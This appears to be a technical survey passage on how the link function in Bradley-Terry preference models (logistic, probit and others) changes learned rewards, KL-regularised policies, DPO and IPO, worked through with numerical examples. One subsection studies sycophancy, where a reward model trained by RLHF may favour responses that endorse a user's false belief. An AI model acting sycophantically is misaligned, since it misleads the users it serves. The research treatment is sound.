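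The probit has a convenience of its own when the aim is to track uncertainty about the rewards. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), on finding the language model that best suits a user from a short series of pairwise comparisons, uses the probit link for this reason. The method places a Gaussian process prior on the rewards, which gives each option an estimate with a normally distributed error and lets similar options inform each other. If the current belief about a gap is normal with mean m and standard deviation v, the predicted probability of preference, averaged over that belief, has a closed form:

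Φ(m/√(1 + v²))

With m = 2.33, the prediction is 0.99 if there is no uncertainty and 0.95 if v = 1. The lower prediction indicates that another comparison of the same two options might still be informative. The logistic link has no such formula, so people commonly replace it with a rescaled probit. The probit's advantage matters little to a developer who trains a large network by gradient descent and keeps a single reward for each response.

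## Checking whether the link changes the rewards

A misspecified link differs from the link that generated the preferences. It can reverse the order of two responses, or keep the order but distort the ratios between reward gaps. Stretching every gap by the same factor is harmless because it only changes the unit. A developer who samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward needs only the right order, but the KL-regularised policy also depends on the gaps.

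To separate the effect of the link from sampling error, suppose labellers judge each pair so many times that the share of votes for response i over response j equals its true probability, p_ij. Suppose also that the developer can freely adjust each response's reward. In most of the examples below, the labellers' choices follow the probit link and the developer fits the rewards using the logistic link.

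### Why a balanced design keeps the order

In a balanced design, labellers compare every pair of responses equally often. Let s_i be the fitted reward of response i, and q_ij the probability of preferring i to j that the logistic link assigns to the gap s_i − s_j. Each vote for i over j pulls s_i up by 1 − q_ij, and each vote against i pulls it down by q_ij. The average pull from this pair is

p_ij(1 − q_ij) − (1 − p_ij)q_ij = p_ij − q_ij

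At the best fit, the pulls on each response cancel, so

Σ_j p_ij = Σ_j q_ij

The logistic fit therefore gives every response the right expected total of wins, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

If i has a higher true reward than k, then i beats any other response j with probability F(r_i − r_j), and k beats j with the smaller probability F(r_k − r_j), because the true link F is increasing. When i is compared with k, i wins more than half the time. The true total of i is therefore higher than that of k. By the same reasoning, if s_i were equal to or lower than s_k, the fitted total of i could not be higher than that of k. But the fitted totals equal the true ones, so s_i must be higher than s_k, and the fitted rewards put the responses in the right order even though the link is wrong.

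Only the logistic loss matches the totals, but the conclusion also holds for other fitted links. If a fit ranks k above i although i has the higher true reward, swapping their fitted rewards would make the votes more probable, because i beats every shared opponent more often than k does. That fit therefore can't be the best one. A tie can't be the best fit either, because slightly raising i's reward and lowering k's would also make the votes more probable.

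The proof does not need equal frequencies. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) consider pairs of responses drawn independently from one policy, which may produce some responses much more often than others. They prove that the best Bradley-Terry fit then matches each response's probability of beating a random draw from that policy. This probability is higher for responses with higher true rewards, so the order is again right. Comparing every response with the same anchor also gives the right order, because each fitted gap is then an increasing function of the true one. In all these designs, the responses are compared with the same alternatives in the same proportions.

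The proof assumes that all labellers share one set of rewards. If they disagree about what is good, one response can win most comparisons against another without having a higher average reward.

### A chain of comparisons that reverses two responses

The link can change the order of the rewards when responses are compared with different alternatives. For example, four responses might have true probit rewards of 0 for C, 1.1 for D, 2.1 for A and 2.2 for B. If labellers compared A and B directly, 54% would prefer B. But the developer collects only three kinds of comparison: A with C, D with C, and B with D.

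Labellers pick A over C with probability 0.982, which implies a reward gap of 4.01 under the logistic link. They pick D over C and B over D with probability 0.864 each, which implies a gap of 1.85 for each pair. With C's reward set to zero, the logistic fit gives A a reward of 4.01 and B a reward of 3.70, so it predicts that only 42% of labellers prefer B to A.

The order reverses because the logistic gap grows faster than the probit gap at high probabilities. A single step of 2.1 on the probit scale becomes 4.01 on the logistic scale, while two steps of 1.1 together become 3.70. The fit therefore makes the gap from A's one lopsided comparison too large relative to the gap from the two moderate comparisons that connect B to C.

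The table shows what the logistic fit would give for the same responses under three designs.

| Response | True probit reward | Chain: A–C, D–C, B–D | All six pairs equally often | Each response against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.1 | 1.85 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| A | 2.1 | 4.01 | 3.70 | 4.01 |
| B | 2.2 | 3.70 | 3.86 | 4.26 |

The balanced design and the comparisons against C both rank B above A, as the proof shows they must, but neither recovers the correct spacing between rewards. The true gap between D and C is 11 times the gap between B and A. The fitted ratio is 11.8 with the balanced design, which uses all six pairs, and 7.3 with the comparisons against C. A correct probit fit would recover the true rewards under all three designs.

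More votes on the same three pairs would not reveal the reversal in the chain, because the logistic fit reproduces all three probabilities exactly. A test set of A–C, D–C and B–D comparisons would therefore show no error. The reversal can also occur when A and B are not nearly tied. With D halfway between B and C, B's true reward could rise to 2.36 before the fit ranked B above A, and by then 60% of labellers would prefer B to A.

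Fitting a probit to labellers who follow the logistic link produces the opposite bias, because it overstates the combined size of two moderate steps relative to one large step. If the true logistic rewards are 0 for C, 2 for D, 4 for B and 4.2 for A, the same chain gives B a higher probit reward (2.36) than A (2.18), although 55% of labellers prefer A to B.

The problem arises only under two conditions. First, preferences must be strong enough to reach the part of the curve where the links diverge. If all four probit rewards in the original example are halved, the chain gives A 1.76 and B 1.78, which is the right order. Second, direct comparisons between A and B must be very scarce. If labellers compare A with B as often as each of the other three pairs, the fitted reward of B exceeds that of A by 0.13, close to the logistic gap of 0.16 that the true preference implies. Even one A–B comparison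 for every eight on each of the other pairs restores the order, because lowering the probability of A over C by less than one percentage point removes much of the excess gap.

### Why language-model data resemble the chain

Preference datasets for language models are much sparser than a balanced design, because each response usually appears in only one comparison. A prompt with only two responses has no chain of comparisons and no common opponent. The reward model can relate responses from different comparisons only through features computed with its shared weights.

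These features can recreate the chain on a larger scale. Suppose A, B, C and D are kinds of response, and a reward model gives every response of one kind the same reward. Some prompts produce pairs of kinds A and C, others D and C, and others B and D. The averaged loss is the same as in the example with four single responses, so the fit reverses A and B in the same way. This can happen even if one policy generates both responses to every prompt, because its draws are independent within each prompt but pooling different prompts can still give the kinds different opponents. A developer who compares each new model's responses only with those of the previous model would create a similar chain.

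Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define connectivity, a measure of how well a dataset ties responses together. It divides how much two reward functions' reward gaps differ on the pairs in the data by how much their rewards differ on the responses of interest, and takes the lowest ratio over all pairs of functions. If connectivity is low, two reward functions can nearly agree on every observed comparison and still disagree elsewhere. In the example, with a separate reward for each of the four responses and equal evaluation weight on all four, connectivity is 0.78 for the chain, 2.0 after adding A–B comparisons, and 2.67 for the balanced design.

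Pukdee and colleagues applied the measure to real data by training linear reward models on text representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. They used 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all the reward models on UltraFeedback comparisons. The margin in the table is the size of the learned reward gaps. These connectivity values come from a different class of reward functions, so they can't be compared with those for the four-response example.

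| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity, both focused on safety, gave the least accurate reward models. But the relationship is loose. PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite its lower connectivity, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because it matched the test data. The experiment also doesn't measure how often a wrong link reverses the order of two responses, because all four reward models used the logistic loss and the test labels came from another reward model, so they reflect a single set of scores. The results do support the claim that common datasets differ greatly in how much information they give about pairs outside the training data, which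 is where the chain went wrong.

### How the fitted rewards depend on the sampled pairs

In the four-response example, B's logistic reward was 3.70, 3.86 or 4.26, depending on which pairs the developer chose. Pukdee and colleagues explain this by showing that the expected Bradley-Terry loss is, apart from a constant, the average divergence between the true and fitted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The weights don't affect the solution if the model can fit all the pairs. Otherwise, training reduces errors on common pairs even when that increases errors on rare ones, and pairs that never appear have no influence.

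Munos and colleagues prove a general version of this result for pairs drawn from a policy. If no Bradley-Terry rewards reproduce the preferences, then drawing the pairs from some other policy that can produce the same responses changes the fitted rewards. Their proof starts from a pair y and y′ whose preference probability the fit gets wrong. If y′ becomes more common in the data, y's true chance of beating a random opponent changes by a different amount than the old fit predicts. The old fit then no longer matches how often y wins, so the rewards have to change.

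With a probit labeller and a logistic fit, this effect can be small. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If the policy produces all three equally often, the fitted gaps between neighbouring responses are both 1.73. If it produces the lower two 45% of the time each and the top one 10%, the gaps are 1.68 and 1.74. The ratio of the gaps should be 1 but is off by about 3%, and the order of the responses is unchanged. The effect can be much larger when the preferences don't fit any set of scores.

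Because the dependence disappears when a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, it is useful to know when that happens. Pukdee and colleagues identify a sufficient condition that doesn't mention noise in the labeller's judgement. Suppose that for each prompt, the chosen response comes from a distribution p₊ and the rejected one independently from a distribution p₋. Given two responses y and y′, Bayes' rule makes the odds that y is the chosen one

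[p₊(y)/p₋(y)] ÷ [p₊(y′)/p₋(y′)]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with reward r(y) = log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). A developer who makes synthetic comparisons from separate "good" and "bad" generators can therefore ensure that the logistic link holds. Conversely, any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model could have come from some such pair of distributions, even if the data did not. The independence condition fails when someone creates the chosen response by editing the rejected one, which Pukdee and colleagues treat as a warning that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong for the data.

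They also fitted a Bradley-Terry model to synthetic preferences that no such model could fit exactly, but whose best Bradley-Terry approximation was known. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted rewards were about as close to that best approximation as in a matched experiment where the preferences did follow a Bradley-Terry model. The average error in the preference probabilities was 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 in the matched experiment. More data made the rewards more stable, but the rewards settled on an approximation that still mispredicted individual pairs.

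### A reversal between groups of responses

The average reward of a group of responses can matter as much as which of two responses gets the higher reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to endorse a user's false belief. They compare the average learned reward of responses that agree with the user and responses that correct the user. The difference predicts whether light optimisation will make agreement more common.

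The bias in the labels is measured as the average reward gap over every pair of an agreeing and a correcting response, where each gap is F⁻¹ of the pair's preference probability. If F is the true link, this measure equals the difference in average learned reward between agreeing and correcting responses. If F is wrong, the two can have opposite signs, as in this example with four responses. Responses a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct them. Labellers prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. They also slightly prefer b to a, and prefer both c and d to a.

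The logistic bias measure is +0.32, which favours agreement, but the Bradley-Terry fit gives agreeing responses an average reward 0.066 lower than correcting ones. The main reason is that b is preferred to d 98% of the time, which adds a very large gap to the bias measure. The fit cannot reproduce that gap and also match the other comparisons, and the pair of b and d makes up only 10% of the draws.

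The same example shows how strongly the rewards can depend on sampling. The table compares the published fit with the fit for a balanced design. Only differences between rewards in the same column are meaningful.

| Response | Share of the policy's responses | Fitted reward, pairs drawn from the policy | Fitted reward, all pairs equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (agrees) | 10% | −0.27 | −0.49 |
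| b (agrees) | 50% | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| c (corrects) | 30% | 0.15 | −0.22 |
| d (corrects) | 10% | −0.28 | 0.35 |

The labellers' preferences are the same in both columns, but in the balanced design response d rises from last place to second, almost level with b. When responses are weighted by the policy's own shares, agreeing ones now have an average reward about 0.3 higher than correcting ones.

The labellers prefer b to d, d to c and c to b. No link can reproduce this cycle, because the model gives each item a single score. The example therefore does not show that the logistic link is worse than any other.

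Even without any cycle, and even if it ranks every individual response correctly, a wrong link can still reverse which of two groups has the higher average reward. Suppose that 80% of agreeing responses beat a correcting response with probability 0.75, and the other 20% beat it with probability 0.008. If every comparison is against that correcting response, both links fit the data exactly and give the same order. But the average reward of the agreeing responses, relative to the correcting one, is +0.06 under the probit link and −0.09 under the logistic link. The sign changes because the logistic link assigns a larger penalty to the rare, very bad responses, relative to its reward for the common, moderately good ones.

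Shapira and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage. Let B be the logistic bias measure and ε the average error in the fitted probabilities for pairs of an agreeing and a correcting response. If all the true and fitted probabilities for these pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, the difference in average learned reward is at least

B − ε/(δ(1 − δ))

An average error of one percentage point can lower the difference by up to 0.11 when δ = 0.1, and by up to 0.51 when δ = 0.02. The logistic curve and the best-rescaled probit differ by at most about one percentage point, so the bound doesn't rule out a substantial change when some preferences are nearly unanimous. The bound is a worst case, however, and the actual change may be much smaller.

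### Sensitivity near certainty

Nearly unanimous preferences are a weak point of the logistic fit even when the link is correct. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, ask how much the predicted preference between A and B changes when the probability for another pair changes slightly. If p is the probability of preferring A to C and q that of preferring C to B, the chain rule for links gives the probability of preferring A to B as F(F⁻¹(p) + F⁻¹(q)). Its rate of change with p is

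f(F⁻¹(p) + F⁻¹(q)) / f(F⁻¹(p))

where f is the density of the noise difference. As p approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero. If q is small enough to bring the sum of the two gaps back near zero, the numerator stays large. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the rate can then exceed any limit, for every smooth, symmetric link whose probabilities approach 0 and 1 in the tails.

The paper's example has p = 0.99 and q = 0.02, for which the logistic link predicts that 67% of labellers prefer A to B. If two training runs instead learn p = 0.9801 and p = 0.9999, for instance because of different random seeds, this difference of two percentage points on one pair moves the prediction for A and B from 50% to 99.5%. The 99.5% follows from the paper's own formula, although the printed figure is 0.96.

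Ordinary sampling error can also have a large effect. With 1,000 votes on a pair whose true probability is 0.99, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. The rate of change in this example is 22, so the standard error of the implied probability for A against B is about 7 percentage points.

The link affects how severe the problem is. The rate of change is highest when the predicted preference between A and B is 50%, and the next table gives this maximum for two values of p.

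| Link | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Probit | 15 | 118 |
| Logistic | 25 | 250 |
| Laplace | 50 | 500 |

Links with heavier tails are more sensitive because the same small change in a probability near 1 corresponds to a larger change in reward. The probit link's lighter tail reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it, so sensitivity alone is a weak reason to prefer the probit. It also does not show which link better describes labellers.

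Xu and Kankanhalli also calculate that, for the logistic link, the rate exceeds 2 on about 7% of the square of possible values of p and q, and exceeds 10 on only 0.3%. If a dataset contains mostly moderate preferences, large amplification will be rare. The danger is greater when nearly unanimous comparisons are the only connection between responses of similar quality, as the A–C comparison was in the chain.

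### Preserved order with distorted spacing

Distorted spacing is most visible when a system uses its scores as probabilities. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that predicts what will happen when a simulated robot arm pushes a cube past a protected object. For each push, the model assigns probabilities to 12 outcomes, nine of which are hazards such as dropping the cube. A controller executes the push if the total probability of a hazard is below a threshold.

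The training data were comparisons between two candidate outcomes. An automatic judge saw the real outcome and picked the candidate closer to it. The Bradley-Terry loss treated the model's log-probabilities as rewards, so the probability of picking outcome w over outcome l was p(w)/(p(w) + p(l)). This assumes that an outcome wins comparisons in proportion to how often it happens, but the judge chose by closeness to the real outcome.

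Suppose an object can stop at position 1, 2 or 3, and it stops at 1 half the time, at 3 half the time, and never at 2. Position 2 beats position 1 whenever the object stops at 3, and beats position 3 whenever the object stops at 1. Every pair therefore splits evenly, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives each position a probability of one third, even though the object never stops at 2.

Shi and colleagues found the same effect in their simulation. Before Bradley-Terry training, the model's average error in hazard probability was 2.4 percentage points on unseen layouts. The training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability to outcomes that never occurred among the 80 simulated variations of a push. More comparisons didn't help, because even the best possible Bradley-Terry fit placed 38 points on those outcomes. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that accounted for the judge's rule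 kept the misplaced probability at or below 1.4 points. The comparisons therefore contained enough information for accurate probabilities, and the wrong likelihood caused the distortion.

The order of the pushes by risk changed much less than the hazard probabilities. With the threshold chosen before training, the controller wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%, because the probabilities were too high. Raising the threshold from 0.23 to between 0.42 and 0.46 brought its performance to within one percentage point of the controller trained with the correct likelihood. A new threshold can compensate for inflated probabilities only if riskier pushes still tend to have higher scores. But choosing that threshold required the true outcome frequencies, which the comparisons were supposed to replace.

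The order changed in some cases. A theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues build on, states that when pairs are drawn uniformly, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks outcomes by their average probability of winning, even if the judge responds to a context hidden from the learner. In the main experiment, most candidates came from the model's own predictions rather than a uniform draw, and the best fit differed from that ranking in 107 of 153 conditions. The controller also became worse at choosing between the pushes available in one layout, a task with no threshold to adjust. Compared with the correct likelihood, Bradley-Terry training raised the average loss from suboptimal choices by 4.7 and 5.9 percentage points in two runs. The misplaced probability was spread unevenly across the pushes, so some comparisons between them were wrong.

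## Checking whether the link changes the policy

A link that distorts the reward gaps changes a model's behaviour only if the method that turns rewards into a policy uses those gaps. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the rewards. The KL-regularised policy depends on the gaps but not on their unit. DPO's training loss includes the link.

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, whether it leads by 0.01 or 10. Applying an increasing function to all the rewards doesn't change which response is kept, so the link matters here only if it reverses the order of two responses, as in the chain example above.

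Sun and colleagues use this fact to argue that reward modeling doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. They call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks responses as the true reward does. They assume only that labellers make fewer mistakes as the gap in true reward widens, which holds for both the logistic and the probit link. They prove that a reward model that matches almost all the labels must also match the true order on most pairs. This guarantee is weak at realistic noise levels. By their formula, matching 99% of the labels guarantees at best a 60% match with the true order, and if labellers are wrong on 10% of pairs, even a perfect reward model matches only 90% of the labels. The previous section's proof for balanced designs better supports the claim that a wrong link preserves the order.

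One alternative to Bradley-Terry is an ordinary classifier that takes a single response, without its opponent, and predicts whether it won its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward. This method needs no link function for pairs because it estimates how often a response beats a typical opponent.

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They used three open-weight language models with and without fine-tuning, two public datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, and between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons. They replaced the labellers with an existing "golden" reward model and added noise that made between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses, and the golden model scored the pick.

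The classifiers generally picked better responses than Bradley-Terry, and their lead grew as the labels became noisier, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated labellers followed the logistic link exactly, so the Bradley-Terry loss had the right link and still did worse in many of these comparisons. The difference must come from how well each method handles noisy labels, and a correct link does not guarantee the best policy.

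The main experiments did not include a probit model. They also could not detect a change in the spacing of the rewards, because best-of-500 depends only on their order. Sun and colleagues chose best-of-500 partly because reinforcement learning would have required fine-tuning a separate language model for each of the 12,000 setups.

### What the KL penalty absorbs

The KL-regularised policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/λ). Suppose that a second link produces the rewards

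r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + h(x)

where x is the prompt, a is a positive constant and h(x) is a shift that can differ between prompts but not between responses to the same prompt. If the developer also changes the penalty from λ to aλ, the exponential becomes

e^(r′(x, y)/(aλ)) = e^(r(x, y)/λ) · e^(h(x)/(aλ))

The last factor is the same for every response to the prompt, so it also multiplies the normalising sum Z and cancels, leaving the policy unchanged. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves the part about shifts for the Bradley-Terry, Thurstone and Plackett-Luce models, using a penalty equivalent to a uniform reference policy.

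No other change of rewards has this property. If two reward functions r and r′, with penalties λ and λ′, give the same policy, taking logarithms shows that r′/λ′ − r/λ can't vary between responses to the same prompt. So r′ must equal a · r + h(x), with a = λ′/λ. Because developers use one λ for all prompts, a must be the same for every prompt.

Adjusting λ can therefore cancel the effect of changing the link only if the change multiplies every reward gap, on every prompt, by the same number. Switching between the logistic and probit links nearly meets this condition when all preferences are moderate, but not when the dataset also contains preferences of 99%. A λ that matches the two policies on the moderate preferences then leaves them different on the strong ones.

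Some reinforcement-learning methods remove more of the difference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) among the methods that normalise rewards within a group. In its usual form, GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group has only two distinct rewards, the normalised values don't depend on the gap between them, so the link has no effect on the reward signal. With three or more, the normalised values keep the rewards' relative spacing, which still depends on the link.

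A developer may instead compare rewards across prompts, for instance by pooling all the responses and keeping the top tenth for further training. The result then depends on the shifts h(x), which comparisons within a prompt never determine under any link. Sun and colleagues also trained on comparisons between responses to different prompts, which do provide information about these shifts. The best-of-500 results improved, with the largest gains when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality.

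### A reversal between two policies

Two links can produce the same ranking of all the responses but opposite rankings of two policies. Suppose that labellers prefer A to B 99% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. One policy always produces B, and the other produces A 9% of the time and C 91% of the time. The table sets the reward of B to zero.

| Link | Reward of A | Reward of C | Average reward of the mixture |
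|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 4.595 | −0.405 | +0.045 |
| Probit | 2.326 | −0.253 | −0.021 |

Both links fit the two preferences exactly and rank A above B above C. But a developer who chose the policy with the higher average reward would choose the mixture under the logistic link and B under the probit.

The two links disagree over a small range of mixtures. The logistic link favours the mixture when A's share is above 8.1%, and the probit link favours it above 9.8%. If labellers preferred A to B 99.9% of the time, the thresholds would be 5.5% and 7.6%. If they preferred A only 90% of the time, the thresholds would be 15.6% and 16.5%, so few pairs of policies would fall between them.

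Which policy is better depends on how much better A is than B compared with how much worse C is than B. We can infer those amounts from pairwise choices only by making an assumption about noise, so collecting more votes on the same pairs can't settle the question. Asking labellers to compare B with a random draw from the mixture wouldn't settle it either. They would pick the draw 0.09 × 0.99 + 0.91 × 0.40 = 45% of the time, so B would win a majority vote, even though the mixture has the higher average reward if the labellers follow the logistic link.

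### Dividing a KL budget between prompts

The link also affects which prompts change the policy most. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has two possible responses that the reference policy produces equally often. Labellers prefer the better response 99% of the time on the first prompt and 60% of the time on the second.

If two responses differ in reward by d, the KL-regularised policy produces the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/λ)). With logistic rewards and λ = 1, these probabilities match the labellers' preferences of 99% and 60%, and the total KL divergence over the two prompts is 0.657. With probit rewards, λ must be 0.525 to give the same total.

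| Link | λ | Better response, near-certain prompt | Better response, near-even prompt | KL, near-certain prompt | KL, near-even prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 99.0% | 60.0% | 0.637 | 0.020 |
| Probit | 0.525 | 98.8% | 61.8% | 0.629 | 0.028 |

Switching to the probit moves some of the KL budget from the near-certain prompt to the near-even one, whose share rises by 40%. The change in behaviour is small because the near-certain prompt receives more than 95% of the budget under either link. When the penalty is strong and the policy barely moves, the KL on each prompt is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, and the near-even prompt receives 0.8% of the budget under the logistic link and 1.2% under the probit. When the penalty is very weak, both policies almost always produce the better response on both prompts, so the difference disappears.

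### The link inside DPO

DPO minimises −log F(βΔ), where Δ is the policy's margin for the chosen response over the rejected one. Suppose labellers prefer y to y′ with probability p and there are unlimited votes. The expected loss for the pair is

−p · log F(βΔ) − (1 − p) · log F(−βΔ)

which is lowest when F(βΔ) = p. The fitted margin is therefore

Δ = F⁻¹(p)/β

provided that the language model is flexible enough and the preferences fit the link. For β = 0.1 and the logistic link, a preference of 90% gives a margin of 22, and one of 99% gives a margin of 46, which multiplies the odds by about 10²⁰. As p approaches 1, the margin grows without limit.

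*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness of DPO. If labellers always prefer y to y′, the optimal policy never produces y′, however large the KL penalty is. The penalty therefore has the least effect when preferences are strongest.

Real datasets make the problem worse because they contain few votes per pair. If 80% of labellers prefer y, three labellers will all pick it 51% of the time, which makes the observed preference 100%. With a single label per pair, the observed preference is always 100% for one of the two responses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model gives some protection because in practice it underfits such data, which keeps its reward gaps finite. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it needs other measures, such as early stopping.

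Changing to the probit link does not solve this, because its margin still has no upper limit. The margin only grows more slowly, roughly like the square root of 2 log(1/(1 − p)) instead of the logit link's log(1/(1 − p)).

Preference accuracy won't show whether the link changes the policy. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats DPO as a binary prediction problem, in which the sign of the margin determines the predicted preference. Two runs with different links can therefore predict the same preferred response in every held-out comparison while their policies assign very different probabilities to the responses.

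### Replacing log-odds with preference probabilities

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a general objective called ΨPO, which makes the role of the link explicit. In the notation used here, the policy π maximises

average of Ψ(p(y over y′)) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from π, its opponent y′ comes from a fixed policy μ that generated the comparisons, and Ψ is an increasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(p(y over y′)) is simply r(y) − r(y′). The opponent's average reward is a constant, so the objective is the usual KL-regularised one. The same argument works for any other link F if Ψ = F⁻¹, which means that choosing a link amounts to choosing how much a gain in preference probability is worth.

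Under the logistic link, raising a preference from 50% to 60% is worth as much as raising one from 99% to 99.33%. Under the probit, the equivalent increase is from 99% to 99.51%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think such a strong emphasis on near-certain preferences may be undesirable, and propose setting Ψ(p) = p, so that an increase of ten percentage points is worth the same anywhere on the scale. They call this method identity preference optimisation (IPO).

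Under IPO, the reward of a response is the probability that it is preferred to a response drawn at random from μ. This is always between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty stays effective even when preferences are unanimous. IPO also doesn't assume that preferences come from a set of scores. However, because the reward depends on μ, changing μ can change the policy even if the labellers' preferences stay the same.

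The training loss follows from a regression. For a pair in which the first response won, the target for its margin is 1/λ, and for the same pair in reverse order the target is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives, up to a constant,

(Δ − 1/(2λ))²

where Δ is again the margin of the chosen response over the rejected one. Unlike the logistic and probit losses, this loss has a minimum for a single comparison, and it pushes the margin back down if it exceeds 1/(2λ). If a share p of the votes favours one of two responses, the fitted margin is (p − ½)/λ.

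For one pair, IPO's margin is the one that the link F(d) = ½ + d would give, where the noise difference is uniform between −½ and ½. Independent errors with the same distribution can't produce a uniform difference, because its Fourier transform is negative at some frequencies. IPO therefore lies outside the standard family of random-utility models.

The next table compares the fitted margins for a single pair. The logistic column uses β = 0.1, the probit column uses β = 0.1/1.702, and the IPO column uses λ = 0.025 so that it matches the logistic column for preferences near 50%.

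| Preference | Logistic DPO | Probit DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 21.8 | 16.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 39.6 | 19.6 |
| 99.9% | 69.1 | 52.6 | 20.0 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | 20.0 |

IPO also divides the KL budget differently between prompts. In the two-prompt example, at the same total KL of 0.657, it produces the better response 97.8% of the time on the near-certain prompt and 68.5% on the near-even one. The near-even figure is about eight percentage points higher than with the logistic link, whereas the probit added fewer than two. In this example, leaving the random-utility family has a much larger effect than switching between the logistic and probit links within it.

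The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that synthetic experiments by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed DPO overfitting where IPO did not. In one example, the dataset ranks three responses, with the first beating the other two and the second beating the third. With a uniform reference policy, DPO keeps raising the probability of the first response towards 100% at any β. With IPO, how far the policy moves still depends on the penalty λ that the developer chooses, because the loss is lowest when the margins between neighbouring responses are 1/(3λ). For λ = 1, the policy produces the three responses 45%, 32% and 23% of the time, and for λ = 0.1 it produces the first one 96% of the time.

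### A family of convex losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, put DPO and IPO into a larger family they call GPO. They treat each comparison as a classification problem and train the policy with a loss f(βΔ), where f is convex and slopes downwards at zero. Raheja and Pochhi call this family ΨPO, but the two are different because Ψ applies to a preference probability and f to a margin. IPO, for example, has the identity as Ψ and a squared loss as f.

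Tang and colleagues prove that minimising any loss of this kind gives the same policy as first fitting a reward model with f and then finding its KL-regularised policy, provided both routes reach their global optimum. So skipping the reward model doesn't by itself change the effect of the loss.

The paper compares the losses by approximating f near a margin of zero. The first-order term raises the margin and the second-order term penalises its square, so the ratio f″(0)/|f′(0)| measures how strongly the loss holds the policy near the reference at a given β. The table gives this ratio for the smooth losses listed in the paper and for the probit loss, which is not listed but meets the paper's conditions.

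| Loss | f(z), with z = βΔ | Method | f″(0)/\|f′(0)\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | DPO | 0.50 |
| Probit | −log Φ(z) | Thurstone version of DPO | 0.80 |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO | 1 |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − z)² | new | 1 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | new | 1 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | new | 0.50 |

For the same initial restraint, the logistic loss needs about twice the β of the squared loss and 1.6 times the β of the probit loss. The list also includes the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), from the earlier method SLiC. It has no curvature at zero, so the approximation doesn't describe it.

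The losses also differ at large margins. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses always push the margin higher, but with decreasing force. The hinge and truncated squared losses stop pushing at z = 1, and the squared loss pushes the margin back down above that point. Tang and colleagues expect the last three to keep the policy closer to the reference at the same β.

Tang and colleagues tested the losses on a summarisation task. An 11-billion-parameter preference model acted as the "golden" judge, and they scored each policy by its win rate against a fixed baseline. For each loss, they tried a range of β values and evaluated the policy every 2,000 steps over 20,000 steps of training. As the KL divergence from the initial model grew, the win rate first rose and then fell, a sign of over-optimisation. The curves were similar for all the losses and peaked at similar win rates and KL values.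 The exponential loss seemed slightly better, but they caution that the difference may not be statistically significant.

The best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses and about 10 for most of the others. At high β, the policy moved about as far with the exponential loss as with the logistic loss, although the exponential loss has the same ratio in the table as the squared loss. The ratio at zero is therefore only a rough guide to the right β. When the language model PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries in a second evaluation, the losses again performed about equally well, and β mattered more than the choice of loss.

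These results suggest that DPO's weakness with unanimous preferences matters little in practice when the developer tunes β and stops training at the right time. Tang and colleagues note that preferences over real responses are almost never unanimous, and that losses such as the logistic loss behave reasonably well in that case. But the experiment covers one task, and its average win rates could hide shifts between prompts with strong and weak preferences.

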